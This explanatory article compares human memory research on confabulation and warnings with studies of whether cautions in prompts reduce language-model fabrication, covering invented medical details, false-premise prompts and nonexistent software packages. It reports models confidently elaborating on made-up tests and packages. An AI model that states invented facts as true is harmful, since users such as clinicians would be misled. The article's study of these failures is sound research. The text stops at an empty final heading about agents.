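# Can telling a language model not to make things up reduce confabulation? The evidence compared with research on human memory

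## What is confabulation, and what could an instruction change?

Confabulation means stating false or unsupported things as fact, with no intent to deceive. The term comes from neurology. For more than a century, doctors have described how some patients with damaged memories tell untrue stories about themselves and believe them. Psychologists later found milder, related errors in healthy people. Researchers have since applied the term to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models sometimes invent a legal precedent or a date and state it with as little hedging as a correct one.

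People who use language models often add an instruction such as "do not make things up" or "if you are unsure, say that you don't know." It is hard to tell whether this reduces confabulation, because a model that answers fewer questions will make fewer mistakes even if it chooses which ones to skip at random. Psychologists faced the same problem decades ago with witnesses and experimental subjects, and their method for handling it also works for models.

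### Confabulation in people

Henry, a man with damage to the frontal part of his brain, reports correctly that he is married and has four children. When asked how long he has been married, he answers "4 months", though the true figure is 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after 4 months of marriage, he says that he adopted them, which is also false. *Stranger than Fiction*, an essay on everyday confabulation, treats both answers as sincere. Henry has no reliable memory to draw on, so he gives a plausible answer instead.

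Henry gave his false answers in reply to questions, which neurologists call provoked confabulation, while spontaneous confabulation occurs without a question. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, studied 16 patients with severe amnesia to find out whether these are two degrees of one disorder. They counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a false idea, and measured provoked confabulation by the number of words a patient wrongly "remembered" from a list. A 58-year-old woman packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed she had to look after her little boy, though her children were all adults. She produced no false words on the lists. A 42-year-old woman produced 37 false words on the lists but never confabulated in conversation. Schnider and his colleagues concluded that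 the disorders are separate.

An instruction is unlikely to reduce spontaneous confabulation. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, traced it to damage in or near the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that normally signals when a memory does not belong to the present. The signal comes within about 300 milliseconds, before the person has recognised what the memory is. Spontaneous confabulation also has no obvious counterpart in a program that answers questions, so provoked confabulation is the better comparison for language models.

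The traditional explanation for confabulation is that patients fill gaps in their memory to avoid embarrassment. Schnider and colleagues tested this by mixing 15 questions about things that do not exist ("Who is Princess Lolita?") with 15 real ones. Of the 15 fake questions, healthy people answered 0.8 on average, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other amnesic patients 1.1. The differences were not statistically significant, but only five spontaneous confabulators took the test, so it could have detected only a very large difference. *Forms of confabulation*, a 2012 follow-up on which Schnider also worked, found a tendency to fill gaps among patients who gave false answers in conversation, but not among those who added false words to lists. Gap-filling therefore probably explains some provoked confabulation, but not all of it.

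In the 1996 study, patients who produced more false words also tended to recall more true ones (a correlation of 0.76 with recall after a delay). Schnider and his colleagues suggested that provoked confabulation is a side effect of searching broadly through a poor memory. If they are right, anything that makes such a patient more cautious should lose some true memories along with the false ones.

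Healthy people confabulate too. People shown a list of words such as *baker, butter, dough, flour, knife* and *wheat* often recall *bread*, which was not on the list, and many report that they can re-experience seeing it. Puddifoot and Bortolotti (2018), in *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*, argue that the error comes from mechanisms people need, such as the habit of linking things that usually occur together. People can also falsely remember whole events. Pérez-Mata and Diges (2024), in *False memories in forensic psychology*, review experiments in which researchers repeatedly asked people, over several weeks, about a childhood event that never happened, such as getting lost in a shopping centre. About 15% of adults and 25% of children came to remember it in detail, and the figures rose above 35% and 60% when the researchers also had them picture the scene.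 People under pressure to answer a question they cannot answer will often invent something.

### Confabulation in language models

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The text it starts from, called the prompt, includes the user's question, any accompanying documents and the conversation so far. It can also include a system prompt, which an application's developer writes in advance and which normally applies to everything the user asks. The instruction "Do not make things up" can go in the system prompt or in the user's message. In either place, it gives the model more text to continue from but adds no facts to what the model learned in training.

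Researchers disagree about which model errors should be called confabulation. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve the word for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes doesn't, depending only on the random numbers used to pick tokens. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, give the word a nearly opposite meaning, using it for a confident error that no rewording, instruction or change of sampling settings corrects. They call an error that some rewording does correct a "semantic illusion". The wrong sotorasib answer would be a confabulation in the 2024 paper and a semantic illusion in the 2026 one, although Yarin Gal is an author of both. The wider definition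 at the start of this section includes both kinds of error.

Most of this literature uses the term "hallucination". One reason to prefer "confabulation", the neurologists' word, is that it does not suggest the model perceives anything (*Confabulation*, 2024). The words "or unsupported" in the definition also matter. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that a person can confabulate and happen to be right. A model can likewise guess a birthday correctly, and experiments that mark answers only as right or wrong will count that guess as a success.

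One difference between people and models weakens the whole comparison. A witness has an event to remember, whereas a model has only what training left in it and the text in front of it. A better question may bring back a detail that the witness missed when asked a worse one, but if a fact was rare or absent in the training text, the model may have nothing to bring back. The gap narrows when the prompt includes a document, since the model then has a definite source to draw on. It is also unclear whether "sincere" means anything for a model, but the comparison doesn't depend on that. It needs only a count of right, wrong and withheld answers.

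### Criterion, discrimination and retrieval

*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) gives the most useful account of how people withhold answers. A person who is asked a question searches memory for the best candidate answer and judges how likely it is to be correct. If the judged likelihood meets a minimum, called the report criterion, the person gives the answer. If not, the person says "I don't know". The minimum depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

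An instruction could act at any of these steps. It could raise the report criterion, so the person or model needs to be more sure before answering. It could improve discrimination, meaning how well the judgements separate right answers from wrong ones. Or it could change what the search retrieves.

Deciding which answers to withhold takes discrimination, which is easy to confuse with calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. In one extreme case from Koriat and Goldsmith, a person who gives every answer 50% confidence and gets half of them right has perfect calibration but no discrimination. In another, a person who gives 41% to every right answer and 40% to every wrong one is very poorly calibrated, but could use those numbers to separate the right answers from the wrong ones without error.

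Three measures follow from this. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer. The accuracy of answers given is the share of those answers that are correct. A witness who names three of the five people in a room, and no one else, has an accuracy of 100%. If the witness also names someone who wasn't there, it falls to 75%. A false abstention is a refusal to answer a question that one would have got right. False abstentions are the hardest of the three to count, because the experimenter has to find out what the answer would have been, usually by asking again with "I don't know" ruled out.

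### One hundred questions

Suppose a model (or a witness) faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 50% chance on each of another 30, and a 10% chance on each of the last 30. The table gives the expected results for four ways of choosing which to answer.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy of answers given | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
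| All 100 | 54 | 46 | 100% | 54% | 0 |
| The 70 likeliest to be right | 51 | 19 | 70% | 73% | 3 |
| The 40 likeliest to be right | 36 | 4 | 40% | 90% | 18 |
| 40 picked at random | about 22 | about 18 | 40% | 54% | about 32 |

In the bottom row, errors fall from 46 to about 18, a drop of 60%, although the answers were chosen without any judgement. The answers given are exactly as reliable as before, and about 32 correct answers are lost. A report that gave only the error count could present this as a large success. Choosing the best 40 gives the same coverage and leaves 4 errors. A fall in errors, even together with a fall in coverage, therefore does not show better judgement unless the accuracy of the answers given also rises. Koriat and Goldsmith found the same thing in simulations. When confidence had no relation to correctness, withholding answers lost correct ones and left accuracy unchanged.

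Greater caution also loses more right answers for each error it removes. Dropping the worst 30 questions removes 27 errors and loses 3 right answers, which most people would accept. Dropping the next 30 removes 15 errors and loses 15 right answers. Whether to drop those too depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, quantifies the difference. Let H be the share of would-be right answers that the model gives, and F the share of would-be wrong answers that it gives. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Between the best 70 questions and the best 40, only the criterion changes, with c rising from −0.7 to 0.5 while d′ stays at about 1.8. For 40 questions picked at random, d′ is zero.

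Better retrieval would reduce errors with no loss of coverage. If an instruction raised the model's chance of being right on each of the middle 30 questions from 50% to 70%, the model could answer all 100 and get 60 right instead of 54.

### What prompts have moved so far

Research on refusals gives some reason to expect an instruction to move the criterion more easily than discrimination. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. All 13 were more willing to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. The type of prompt accounted for much more of the variation in criterion than in discrimination (partial eta squared of 0.29 against 0.08). One type told models to answer only when the evidence supports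 it, which is similar to telling them not to make things up. Under it, they separated safe from unsafe requests slightly worse than under plain instructions to answer. But the study tested how models separate safe requests from unsafe ones, and they might use a quite different process to separate facts they know from facts they don't. The three most advanced models also received only 28 to 30 requests each.

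*Represented but misread* (2026) reported a similar result on a quite different task, in which models judged whether texts were written by an AI. The prompt gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. The higher figure moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer with either figure. Discrimination also shifted, by amounts the researchers did not consider negligible, so the separation between criterion and discrimination is imperfect.

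Kim and colleagues come closest to addressing this question. They took factual questions that two small models had answered wrongly and tried each one under several wordings and instructions. When they added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of these questions classed as confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and the share classed as expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The drop is striking, but the classification is generous, because a question that the model never got right was no longer classed as a confabulation if the model admitted uncertainty even once across all the versions tried. The count also included only questions the model had already got wrong, so it cannot show how many right answers the same instruction would have prevented.

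### Five kinds of instruction

The instructions that people have tried, on witnesses and on models, fall into five kinds:

1. A ban or caution, such as "do not make things up" or "be accurate".
2. A warning about misleading material, for instance that a word list is built to suggest a missing word, or that a question may rest on a false premise.
3. Permission to abstain: "you may say that you don't know".
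4. A stated cost of error, such as three points off for each wrong answer.
5. Guidance on how to retrieve, as when an interviewer asks a witness to picture the scene again, or a prompt asks a model to list the relevant facts before it answers.

A ban on making things up doesn't indicate which answers are made up, so at most one would expect it to raise the criterion for answering. Permission to abstain offers an alternative to answering, which may matter a good deal for a model because its training may have rewarded guessing. A stated penalty for errors also implies how high the criterion should be. A warning about misleading material is more likely to improve discrimination, because it tells people what to look for. Retrieval guidance is the only one of the five that aims at the search itself. In practice, one instruction can combine several kinds. For example, "If uncertain, say: I don't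 know" gives permission to abstain and also encourages some caution.

People can also avoid error by answering more vaguely, which none of these measures captures. Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) describe people controlling the precision of what they report as well as choosing what to leave out. A witness who says the robber was "somewhere between 20 and 50" has answered the question and is probably right, but has told the police very little.

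## Do warnings reduce false memories in people?

Warnings about misleading material reduce false memories in people but rarely remove them. Most of the evidence comes from two laboratory tasks. In one, people study a list of related words and often recall a related word that wasn't on it, such as *bread*. In the other, people watch an event and then read or hear an account of it that contains some false details.

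### The word-list task

The psychologist James Deese devised the word-list task in 1959, and Roediger and McDermott revived it in *Creating False Memories* (1995). It is now called the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task. The experimenter presents words that people associate with *sleep*, for example, such as *bed*, *rest* and *awake*, but leaves out *sleep* itself, which is called the lure. Participants then either write down every word they remember or mark the words they recognise on a new list of studied words, lures and unrelated words.

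Roediger and McDermott's participants recalled the lure 40% of the time with lists of 12 words. In *False Memory ≠ False Memory*, Ost, Blank and colleagues (2013) gave 120 students five lists of 15 words. The students recognised 85% of the studied words and 68% of the lures, but only 3% of the unrelated words, so they were not saying yes to everything.

Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, review several explanations. One is that each word on the list activates related words in memory, so *sleep* receives activation from the whole list. Participants must then judge whether *sleep* feels familiar because it was on the list or because the other words brought it to mind, which psychologists call source monitoring. Another is that people store both the general meaning of a list and its exact words, but forget the exact words sooner. Coburn,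 Dogra and colleagues (2021), in *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, reviewed 40 articles and concluded that false memories of lures last longer than memories of the studied words, although the results varied considerably.

### Warnings about word lists

Gallo, Roberts and Seamon (1997), in *Remembering Words Not Presented in Lists*, compared three groups. One received no warning, one received a general instruction to avoid false recognition, and one learned about the illusion before studying the lists. The informed group accepted fewer lures (related words that were not on the lists) than either of the other groups, though it still accepted many. The general instruction is the closest human counterpart to telling a model not to make things up.

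People who are warned about the illusion before they study the lists can work out each list's theme, guess the missing theme word and make a mental note that it never appeared. People who are warned only after studying can't do this. In *Associative false recognition occurs without strategic criterion shifts*, Gallo, Roediger and McDermott (2001) compared a group that got no warning with one warned before study and two warned after it. The warning before study considerably reduced false recognition. The warning after study reduced it when none of the lists had contained their theme words, but had little effect when half of them had.

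The late warning gave people a rule for answering, but it didn't help them tell real memories from false ones. If the theme word is never on the list, a warned person can reject any word that sums up a list without consulting memory. If the theme word is on half of the lists, that rule stops working, and the person has to remember whether *sleep* was there.

Forgetting can't explain why the illusion persists despite warnings. *Attempting to Avoid Illusory Memories* (McDermott and Roediger, 1998) reports that false recognition persisted even when the researchers explained the effect to participants and tested them immediately. *Understanding Older Adults' Memory Distortion in the Light of Stereotype Threat* (Mazerolle, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 166 older adults, some of whom read an article about the deceptive lists just before the test. Reading the article made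 no overall difference to how many lures they accepted.

Older people can benefit from a warning that comes earlier. Watson, McDermott and Balota (2004), in *Attempting to avoid false memories in the Deese/Roediger-McDermott paradigm*, had young and old adults study and recall the same 60 words five times, and warned half of each age group before they began. The older adults' false memories changed little from one round to the next, but the warning did reduce them. Gerrie and Garry showed people films with parts missing, and found that a warning before the film did more than one afterwards to stop viewers from "recognising" the missing parts.

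Researchers have argued about whether people accept lures because of what they remember or how they decide. Miller and Wolford (1999) proposed that people accept them because they apply a looser criterion to words that fit the theme of a list. If so, telling people to be stricter should remove most of the errors. Roediger and McDermott (1999), in *False Alarms About False Memories*, replied that fully informed people who try to use a very strict criterion still accept lures at high rates. Miller, Guerin and Wolford (2011), in *The Strategic Nature of False Recognition in the DRM Paradigm*, suggested that people use only two criteria during a test, a loose one for words related to the lists and a strict one for everything else. Warnings they designed around this idea significantly reduced false recognition.

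The criterion probably accounts for some of the errors. But studied words are related to the lists too, so a stricter criterion for related words should also make people miss some studied words. *Strategic Processes In False Recognition Memory* reported the same kind of problem. A forewarning made people more conservative overall instead of reducing the illusion.

### The misinformation task

The misinformation task has three steps. Participants first watch an event, usually in a film or a series of slides. They then receive an account of the event, or questions about it, containing some false details. Finally, they take a memory test about the event itself. In a well-known version from 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues showed people slides of a traffic accident that included a yield sign, and later asked a question in which they called it a stop sign. Many people then remembered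 a stop sign.

To measure the effect, researchers compare memory for these details with memory for control details that the account did not misstate. They can count either how often people remember the original detail or how often they endorse the false one. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combined results from 480 studies, published between 1975 and 2025, with 59,079 participants in total. On average, misinformation lowered accuracy by about 0.74 standard deviations, and warnings given after the misinformation significantly reduced this effect. Results varied so widely between studies that the paper suggests treating the effect as a group of related phenomena.

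The two tasks have less in common than the phrase "false memory" suggests. Ost and colleagues gave both to the same 120 students and found that people who accepted more lures were no more likely to accept misinformation (average correlation −0.01). Their measures were only moderately reliable, which would hide a weak link but probably not a strong one. One difference is that a witness who accepts the stop sign may still have a memory of the yield sign, which a warning can prompt them to try to recall, whereas someone who accepts the lure *sleep* has no true memory that competes with it.

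### How much a late warning helps

Early experiments suggested that a warning given after the misinformation came too late. In 1982, Greene, Flynn and Loftus told some participants that an inexperienced police cadet had written the account they were given. The warning helped only if participants heard it before reading the account. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) reached a more hopeful conclusion. It combined 25 papers in which the warning came after the misinformation, immediately before the memory test. The papers supplied 155 effect sizes, 59 for memory of the original detail and 96 for endorsement of the false one.

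Blank and Launay measured the effect of misinformation with odds ratios. Suppose people answer 80% of control questions correctly, which gives odds of 4 to 1, and 60% of questions about contaminated details, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. The odds ratio is 4 divided by 1.5, or 2.67. A ratio of 1 would mean that the misinformation had no effect.

Some experiments tested people with and without a warning, so comparing the two shows what the warning caused. In these experiments, the warning reduced the odds ratio from 3.40 to 1.47 for memory of the original detail (19 comparisons) and from 4.84 to 2.10 for endorsing the false detail (43 comparisons). Both lower figures are 43% of the higher ones, so Blank and Launay wrote that warnings reduce the effect to 43% of its size.

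This 43% is hard to interpret because a warning that removed the effect completely would lower the ratio to 1, not 0. Counted this way, a perfect warning would still leave 29% of an effect that started at 3.40. The same research produces different results on other scales.

| Scale | Effect left, original detail | Effect left, false detail |
|---|---|---|
| One odds ratio divided by the other | 43% | 43% |
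| Distance of the odds ratio above 1 | 20% | 29% |
| Logarithm of the odds ratio | 31% | 47% |
| Difference in percentage points | 35% | 37% |

In a smaller set of experiments, people who received no warning remembered 74.7% of control details and 51.5% of contaminated ones. With a warning, they remembered 71.4% and 63.3%. They endorsed the false detail 42.3% of the time without a warning and 28.5% of the time with one. Even people who had seen no misinformation about a detail picked the false version 18% to 20% of the time, so the warning removed more than half of the errors above that baseline.

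### What the warning should tell people

Warnings ranged from a remark that the account might contain errors to a statement of exactly which detail was false. More specific warnings did not work reliably better, and neither did warnings that discredited the person who gave the account. However, some types appeared in only a few experiments, so Blank and Launay could have missed a real difference.

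In *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence*, Higham, Blank and Luna told all participants that the account contained misinformation. For half of them, they also coloured each test question, red if the account had contained a false detail about it and green if not. These question-by-question warnings eliminated the misinformation effect, but the general warning alone did not. Higham and colleagues suggest that people who have heard only a general warning, and who can think of only one answer, may take the lack of a competing answer as a sign that nothing is wrong. A detective couldn't colour the questions without already knowing which details were false.

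Explaining why the researchers had planted the misinformation seemed to work best. Blank and Launay call this "enlightenment", and no significant misinformation effect remained after it. But the evidence is limited to three papers, two of which Blank wrote or co-wrote, and the advantage over other warnings was only marginally significant in a more conservative analysis.

*Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2018) tested warnings in a related task. The researchers asked 119 people to pick culprits from photo line-ups and later showed them faces they had not picked, as though these had been their choices. Neither a simple warning nor an explanation of how such a mix-up could happen increased the share who noticed the swap, but people who received the warning beforehand noticed it sooner.

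The type of test may also matter. After a warning, the odds ratio for endorsing false details was 4.11 in recall tests, where people produce the answer themselves, and 1.64 in recognition tests. The recall figure falls to 3.21 without one unusual study of children who overheard rumours. Blank and Launay caution that the difference could be due to chance, since they ran 14 such comparisons on general features of the studies. But a real difference would make sense, because people can answer correctly just by rejecting the false detail when the only other option is the true one, while on an open question they still have to remember the true one.

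Warnings are also less effective when the misinformation is repeated. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, cite a 2003 study in which a warning immediately after the misinformation worked if people had encountered the false detail once, but not if they had encountered it several times.

### How soon the warning has to come

Wulff, Karanian and colleagues, in *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors* (2025), tested whether a warning still works a day later. Participants watched a 22-minute burglary scene from the French film *Rififi*. The next day they heard a narrative that repeated eight details correctly, changed eight and left eight vague. Half took a memory test just before the narrative. Such a test tends to make people learn the narrative better, including its errors. The warning was that nobody had been able to verify the narrative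 and that participants should rely only on the film.

In the first experiment, with 122 people, the warning and the final test came shortly after the narrative. Among people who had taken the earlier test, those who were warned gave the false detail for 38% of the changed items, compared with 58% for those who were not warned. They also gave more correct answers (36% compared with 23%). The warning made no significant difference to people who had not taken the earlier test.

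In a second experiment, with 123 people, the warning and the final test came a day after the narrative. Wulff and colleagues found no significant effect of the warning and concluded that warnings work best soon after misinformation. Among people who had taken the earlier test, those with a warning gave the false detail 37% of the time and those without one 51%. This 14-point gap is smaller than the 20-point gap in the first experiment, but the results don't clearly support that conclusion because, with only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

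Other evidence on delay is mixed. Wulff and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Chan, O'Donnell and Manley in which a warning soon after the misinformation still helped on a test 48 hours later, which suggests that the delay between misinformation and warning matters more than the delay before the test. Ost and colleagues waited a week before warning half of their students, and the warning had no effect. But Blank and Launay's collection included tests up to five weeks after the misinformation, and they found no dependable link between that delay and the size of the misinformation effect that remained after a warning.

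The effect of a warning given in advance may fade. *How do forewarnings and post-warnings affect misinformation reliance?* (2024) examined how much people keep relying on a claim after it is retracted. In two experiments with 337 people, a warning beforehand reduced this reliance, but a warning afterwards did not. After a week, reliance on the claim had increased again among the people warned beforehand.

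### Do warned people reject true details as well?

Blank and Launay describe the harm from a warning as negligible. Memory for contaminated details rose by 11.8 percentage points, while memory for control details fell by 3.3 points, which was not a statistically significant drop. But most of what a real witness remembers is probably uncontaminated, so the smaller loss would apply to many more details. If both estimates are right, a warning reduces the total number of correct answers whenever misinformation has affected fewer than about 22% of the details.

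The loss may also be larger than average for details that the suspect account repeated correctly. In 2007, Gerald Echterhoff and his colleagues described a "tainted truth" effect, in which warned people also distrust these true details because the account mentioned them. Many of the control details in Blank and Launay's analysis couldn't show this effect because the account left them vague or didn't mention them, so their figure of 3.3 points is a weak test of the idea.

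Wulff and colleagues' experiments are a better test because they report accuracy separately for details that the narrative repeated correctly. In the group that benefited most from the warning, accuracy fell from 79% to 68% on those details and from 50% to 44% on details that the narrative had left vague. The warning led this group to give fewer planted answers, but they got about 12 of the 24 questions right with or without it.

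This could be partly due to chance. In the other three comparisons across the two experiments, warned people did better on correctly repeated details, by between 2 and 11 points. But the only group that did worse was also the only one in which the warning clearly worked, as one would expect if distrust of the narrative caused both effects. Confidence in that group also fell, from 80 to 67 (on a scale of 100) for correctly repeated details and from 74 to 63 for changed ones.

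Whether the lost details count as errors depends on how the answer will be used. The warning told people to report only what they saw in the film, so someone who leaves out a true detail because it came from the narrative has followed the instruction. A court would approve of that, but a detective looking for leads would want the detail.

### How warnings might work

A warning before the misinformation can make people read more closely and notice contradictions. In one of Higham and colleagues' experiments, people who noticed a contradiction between the slides and the account later remembered the original detail better, so noticing the misinformation seems to have strengthened the true memory. A warning can help in this way only if it comes before the misinformation, which is probably why early warnings have worked better than later ones in both tasks.

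A later warning can still change how people search their memories. Without one, they tend to look for a single answer and accept the first familiar detail, because they have no reason to think the film and the account disagree. Higham and colleagues call this "search-and-accept". People who expect a contradiction may look for two answers and ask where each came from, which they call "search-and-discriminate". In a 2005 study by Echterhoff and colleagues, warned people took longer to answer and reported more visual detail in their memories of the event. Loftus and colleagues describe a 2020 brain-imaging study in which people saw the event and heard the misinformation. During the memory test, warnings increased activity in visual regions and decreased it in auditory ones, as we would expect if people were going back to what they had seen.

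Blank and Launay's averages don't fit the idea that warnings simply make people more cautious and accept less of everything. General caution should also make people endorse fewer false details that nobody had suggested, but that figure rose slightly, from 17.7% to 19.5%. Caution alone can't explain the gain in Wulff and colleagues' first experiment either. They told participants to answer every question, even by guessing, so participants got more changed details right by giving better answers, not by withholding bad ones. The fall in confidence does suggest that some caution accompanied the better search.

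In signal detection terms, a late warning about misinformation can improve discrimination, whereas a late warning about word lists mostly changes which words people are willing to accept. This is probably because a film and a narrative leave different traces, which a person who checks can often tell apart, while a studied word and a lure differ much less. *The modality effect in false recognition* describes research in which people rejected more lures if the studied material had distinctive perceptual features, apparently because they expected a real memory to include them. Late warnings seem to help most when memory still holds information that distinguishes the true item from the false one. This condition also matters for language models given prompts with planted false details.

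## Does telling a language model not to make things up work?

Warning a language model can reduce confabulation when the prompt contains something false, but it doesn't eliminate errors and can also make the model get true statements wrong. The clearest evidence comes from a warning that told the model what to watch for, which is more specific than "do not make things up."

### Invented details in medical cases

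In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave several models 300 simulated patient descriptions that physicians had checked. Each description contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. The researchers counted how often a model elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining what the result of a nonexistent blood test meant for the patient. They then tried to reduce these errors with a prompt written for that purpose and, separately, by changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token.

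Omar and colleagues found that the prompt reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Changing the temperature made no significant difference, which suggests that the errors were not only due to random sampling. If a model usually identified the test as invented and erred only occasionally, less randomness should have reduced the errors.

The design resembles the misinformation task that psychologists use with people. In both, a seemingly trustworthy source supplies a false detail, and the experimenter checks whether the detail turns up in the answer. The caution can come before the vignette, in the system prompt, or after it, at the end of the user's message, which roughly corresponds to pre-warning and post-warning.

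But a warned witness may still have a true memory to go back to, while a model asked about an invented blood test has no correct version to retrieve. The model can reject the test only by detecting that it has no information about it, so the task is more like asking an amnesic patient about an invented person ("Who is Princess Lolita?"). This is difficult because the model may also have little information about tests that are real but rare.

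For the same reason, a fall in elaboration doesn't prove that a model has become better at spotting inventions. Every vignette contained a fake detail, so a model that questioned every unfamiliar term would do very well, but it would also question genuine but unusual tests that a doctor had ordered. Memory researchers use control details to check for this problem. The 100 orthodontics questions that Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put to five models in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* could serve the same purpose, because 45 of them name something that doesn't exist and the rest do not. Running a set like this with and without a caution would show whether the caution makes models doubt real things too.

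Allaf and Ozcan also object to counting all fabrications equally, since an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol could lead a clinician to do very different things. A caution that stopped only invented citations might halve the error rate but do little for patients.

The vignette researchers do not consider a prompt a sufficient safeguard. In Mount Sinai's press release about the work, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, they call for tools that can spot dubious input and for continued human oversight.

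### A warning about false premises

An older experiment reports the exact wording of its caution and also tests how the caution affects true statements. In *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*, Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2024) inserted "not" into basic facts to produce sentence openings such as "Saturn is not the second largest planet in our solar system because". A good response points out that Saturn *is* the second largest. A bad one explains why it isn't, for instance by claiming it is the sixth largest.

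The researchers gave 150 of these openings to each of three open models and read the responses themselves. The models, LLaMA-2, Vicuna and Orca-2, each have 13 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones. LLaMA-2 corrected the false premise 47% of the time, Orca-2 40% and Vicuna 22%. All the other responses went along with the premise, though some contradicted themselves by also including the right fact.

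The models did this badly even though the basic instruction was to "Complete the given prompt by providing factually correct information." This is about as close as the experiment comes to telling a model not to make things up, and LLaMA-2 still accepted more than half of the false premises. The instruction may have contributed to the problem, because the model also had to complete the sentence, and the natural way to complete a sentence ending in "because" is to give a reason.

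The same models made many errors in another task that asked for accuracy. Varshney and colleagues asked for five facts about each of 30 famous people, using requests such as "Write five accurate statements about" the person. Between 26% and 42% of the statements were false, depending on the model. When the researchers asked for facts that contained a negation, the figure rose to between 59% and 72%. They didn't run these requests without the words about accuracy, so the words may have helped somewhat, but they didn't solve the problem.

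For the sentence openings, the researchers then added a caution: "Note that the prompt can be misleading as well." With this line, LLaMA-2 accepted fewer false premises. The caution pointed to where an error might be, whereas the earlier request for correct information described only the kind of answer wanted. Gallo, Roberts and Seamon found a similar difference between specific and general warnings about word lists. The caution also casts doubt on the source of the information, as Greene, Flynn and Loftus's warning about the police cadet did.

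### What the caution did to true statements

Varshney and colleagues also removed the "not" from each opening, which left 150 true premises, such as "Saturn is the second largest planet in our solar system because". LLaMA-2 handled nearly all of these correctly without a caution, but made more errors when the caution was added.

The near-perfect score on true premises without a caution does not show that LLaMA-2 checked them, because a model that accepted every premise would also get all the true ones right. LLaMA-2 did not accept every premise, but it accepted them very readily, so a caution could improve its overall score just by making it accept fewer of them.

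As a hypothetical example, suppose a model at first accepts 98% of true premises and 53% of false ones, and after a caution accepts 94% and 35%. Its ability to tell true premises from false ones has hardly changed (d′ is about 2 in both cases). The caution has mainly made its criterion for accepting a premise stricter (c rises from about −1.1 to −0.6). The effect on the share of correct responses depends on how common false premises are.

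| Share of prompts with a false premise | Correct without the caution | Correct with the caution |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | 72% | 80% |
| 18% | 89% | 89% |
| 5% | 95% | 93% |

A test in which half of the premises are false therefore overstates how much a caution helps in ordinary use. Most people who ask about Saturn have no false belief about its size, and for them the caution could do slightly more harm than good. It can still be useful, because agreeing with a patient's dangerous misconception is worse than wrongly questioning a harmless truth. Whether a developer should add it to every conversation depends partly on how often users are mistaken.

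The best results came from combining the caution with worked examples. Varshney and colleagues showed LLaMA-2 several openings with good responses before giving it a new one. Examples without the word "not" made little difference to false premises, but they did much to protect the model's performance on true ones. If all the examples contain "not", a model can learn to reject a certain type of sentence, much as forewarned people can learn to reject any word that sums up a list. Including ordinary true sentences among the examples makes this less likely. Even the best combination left considerable room for improvement.

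Two other remedies reduced some errors but caused others. The researchers asked LLaMA-2 to revise its own response by "rectifying the factually incorrect information". This reduced errors on false premises, but the instruction implies that the response contains an error, and the model sometimes made a correct response wrong, usually by inserting a "not". The researchers also tried adding web search results to the prompt, which helped with true premises but made the model considerably worse on false ones. They think the extra material pushed the model to answer the prompt without questioning its premise.

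### Newer models and the wording of a request

Models later than those of 2023 also fail in this way. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests involving things that do not exist. The models fabricated an answer on 94% of prompts about nonexistent npm packages (npm is a public library of ready-made JavaScript code), 87% of prompts about nonexistent packages in the programming language Rust, and 86% of prompts about fictional connections between systems. These averages include four small models, so they do not show how the best systems perform.

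In the same study, fabrication rates for requests framed as documentation and requests framed as questions differed by 21 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 34). A difference that large could hide the effect of a caution or be mistaken for one. If a developer adds "do not invent packages" and also turns a request for documentation into a question, either change could explain a difference in the error rate. Isolating the effect of the caution requires keeping every other word the same. Even then, the result may apply only to the type of request tested, since differences between individual prompts accounted for 34% of the variation in the outcome.

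Prompts that also offer a way to decline can have larger effects. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), one such prompt cut errors from 30–50% to 0–6% in three OpenAI models. A ban alone doesn't offer this option, so a model told only not to invent a package has to infer that it may say the package doesn't exist.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

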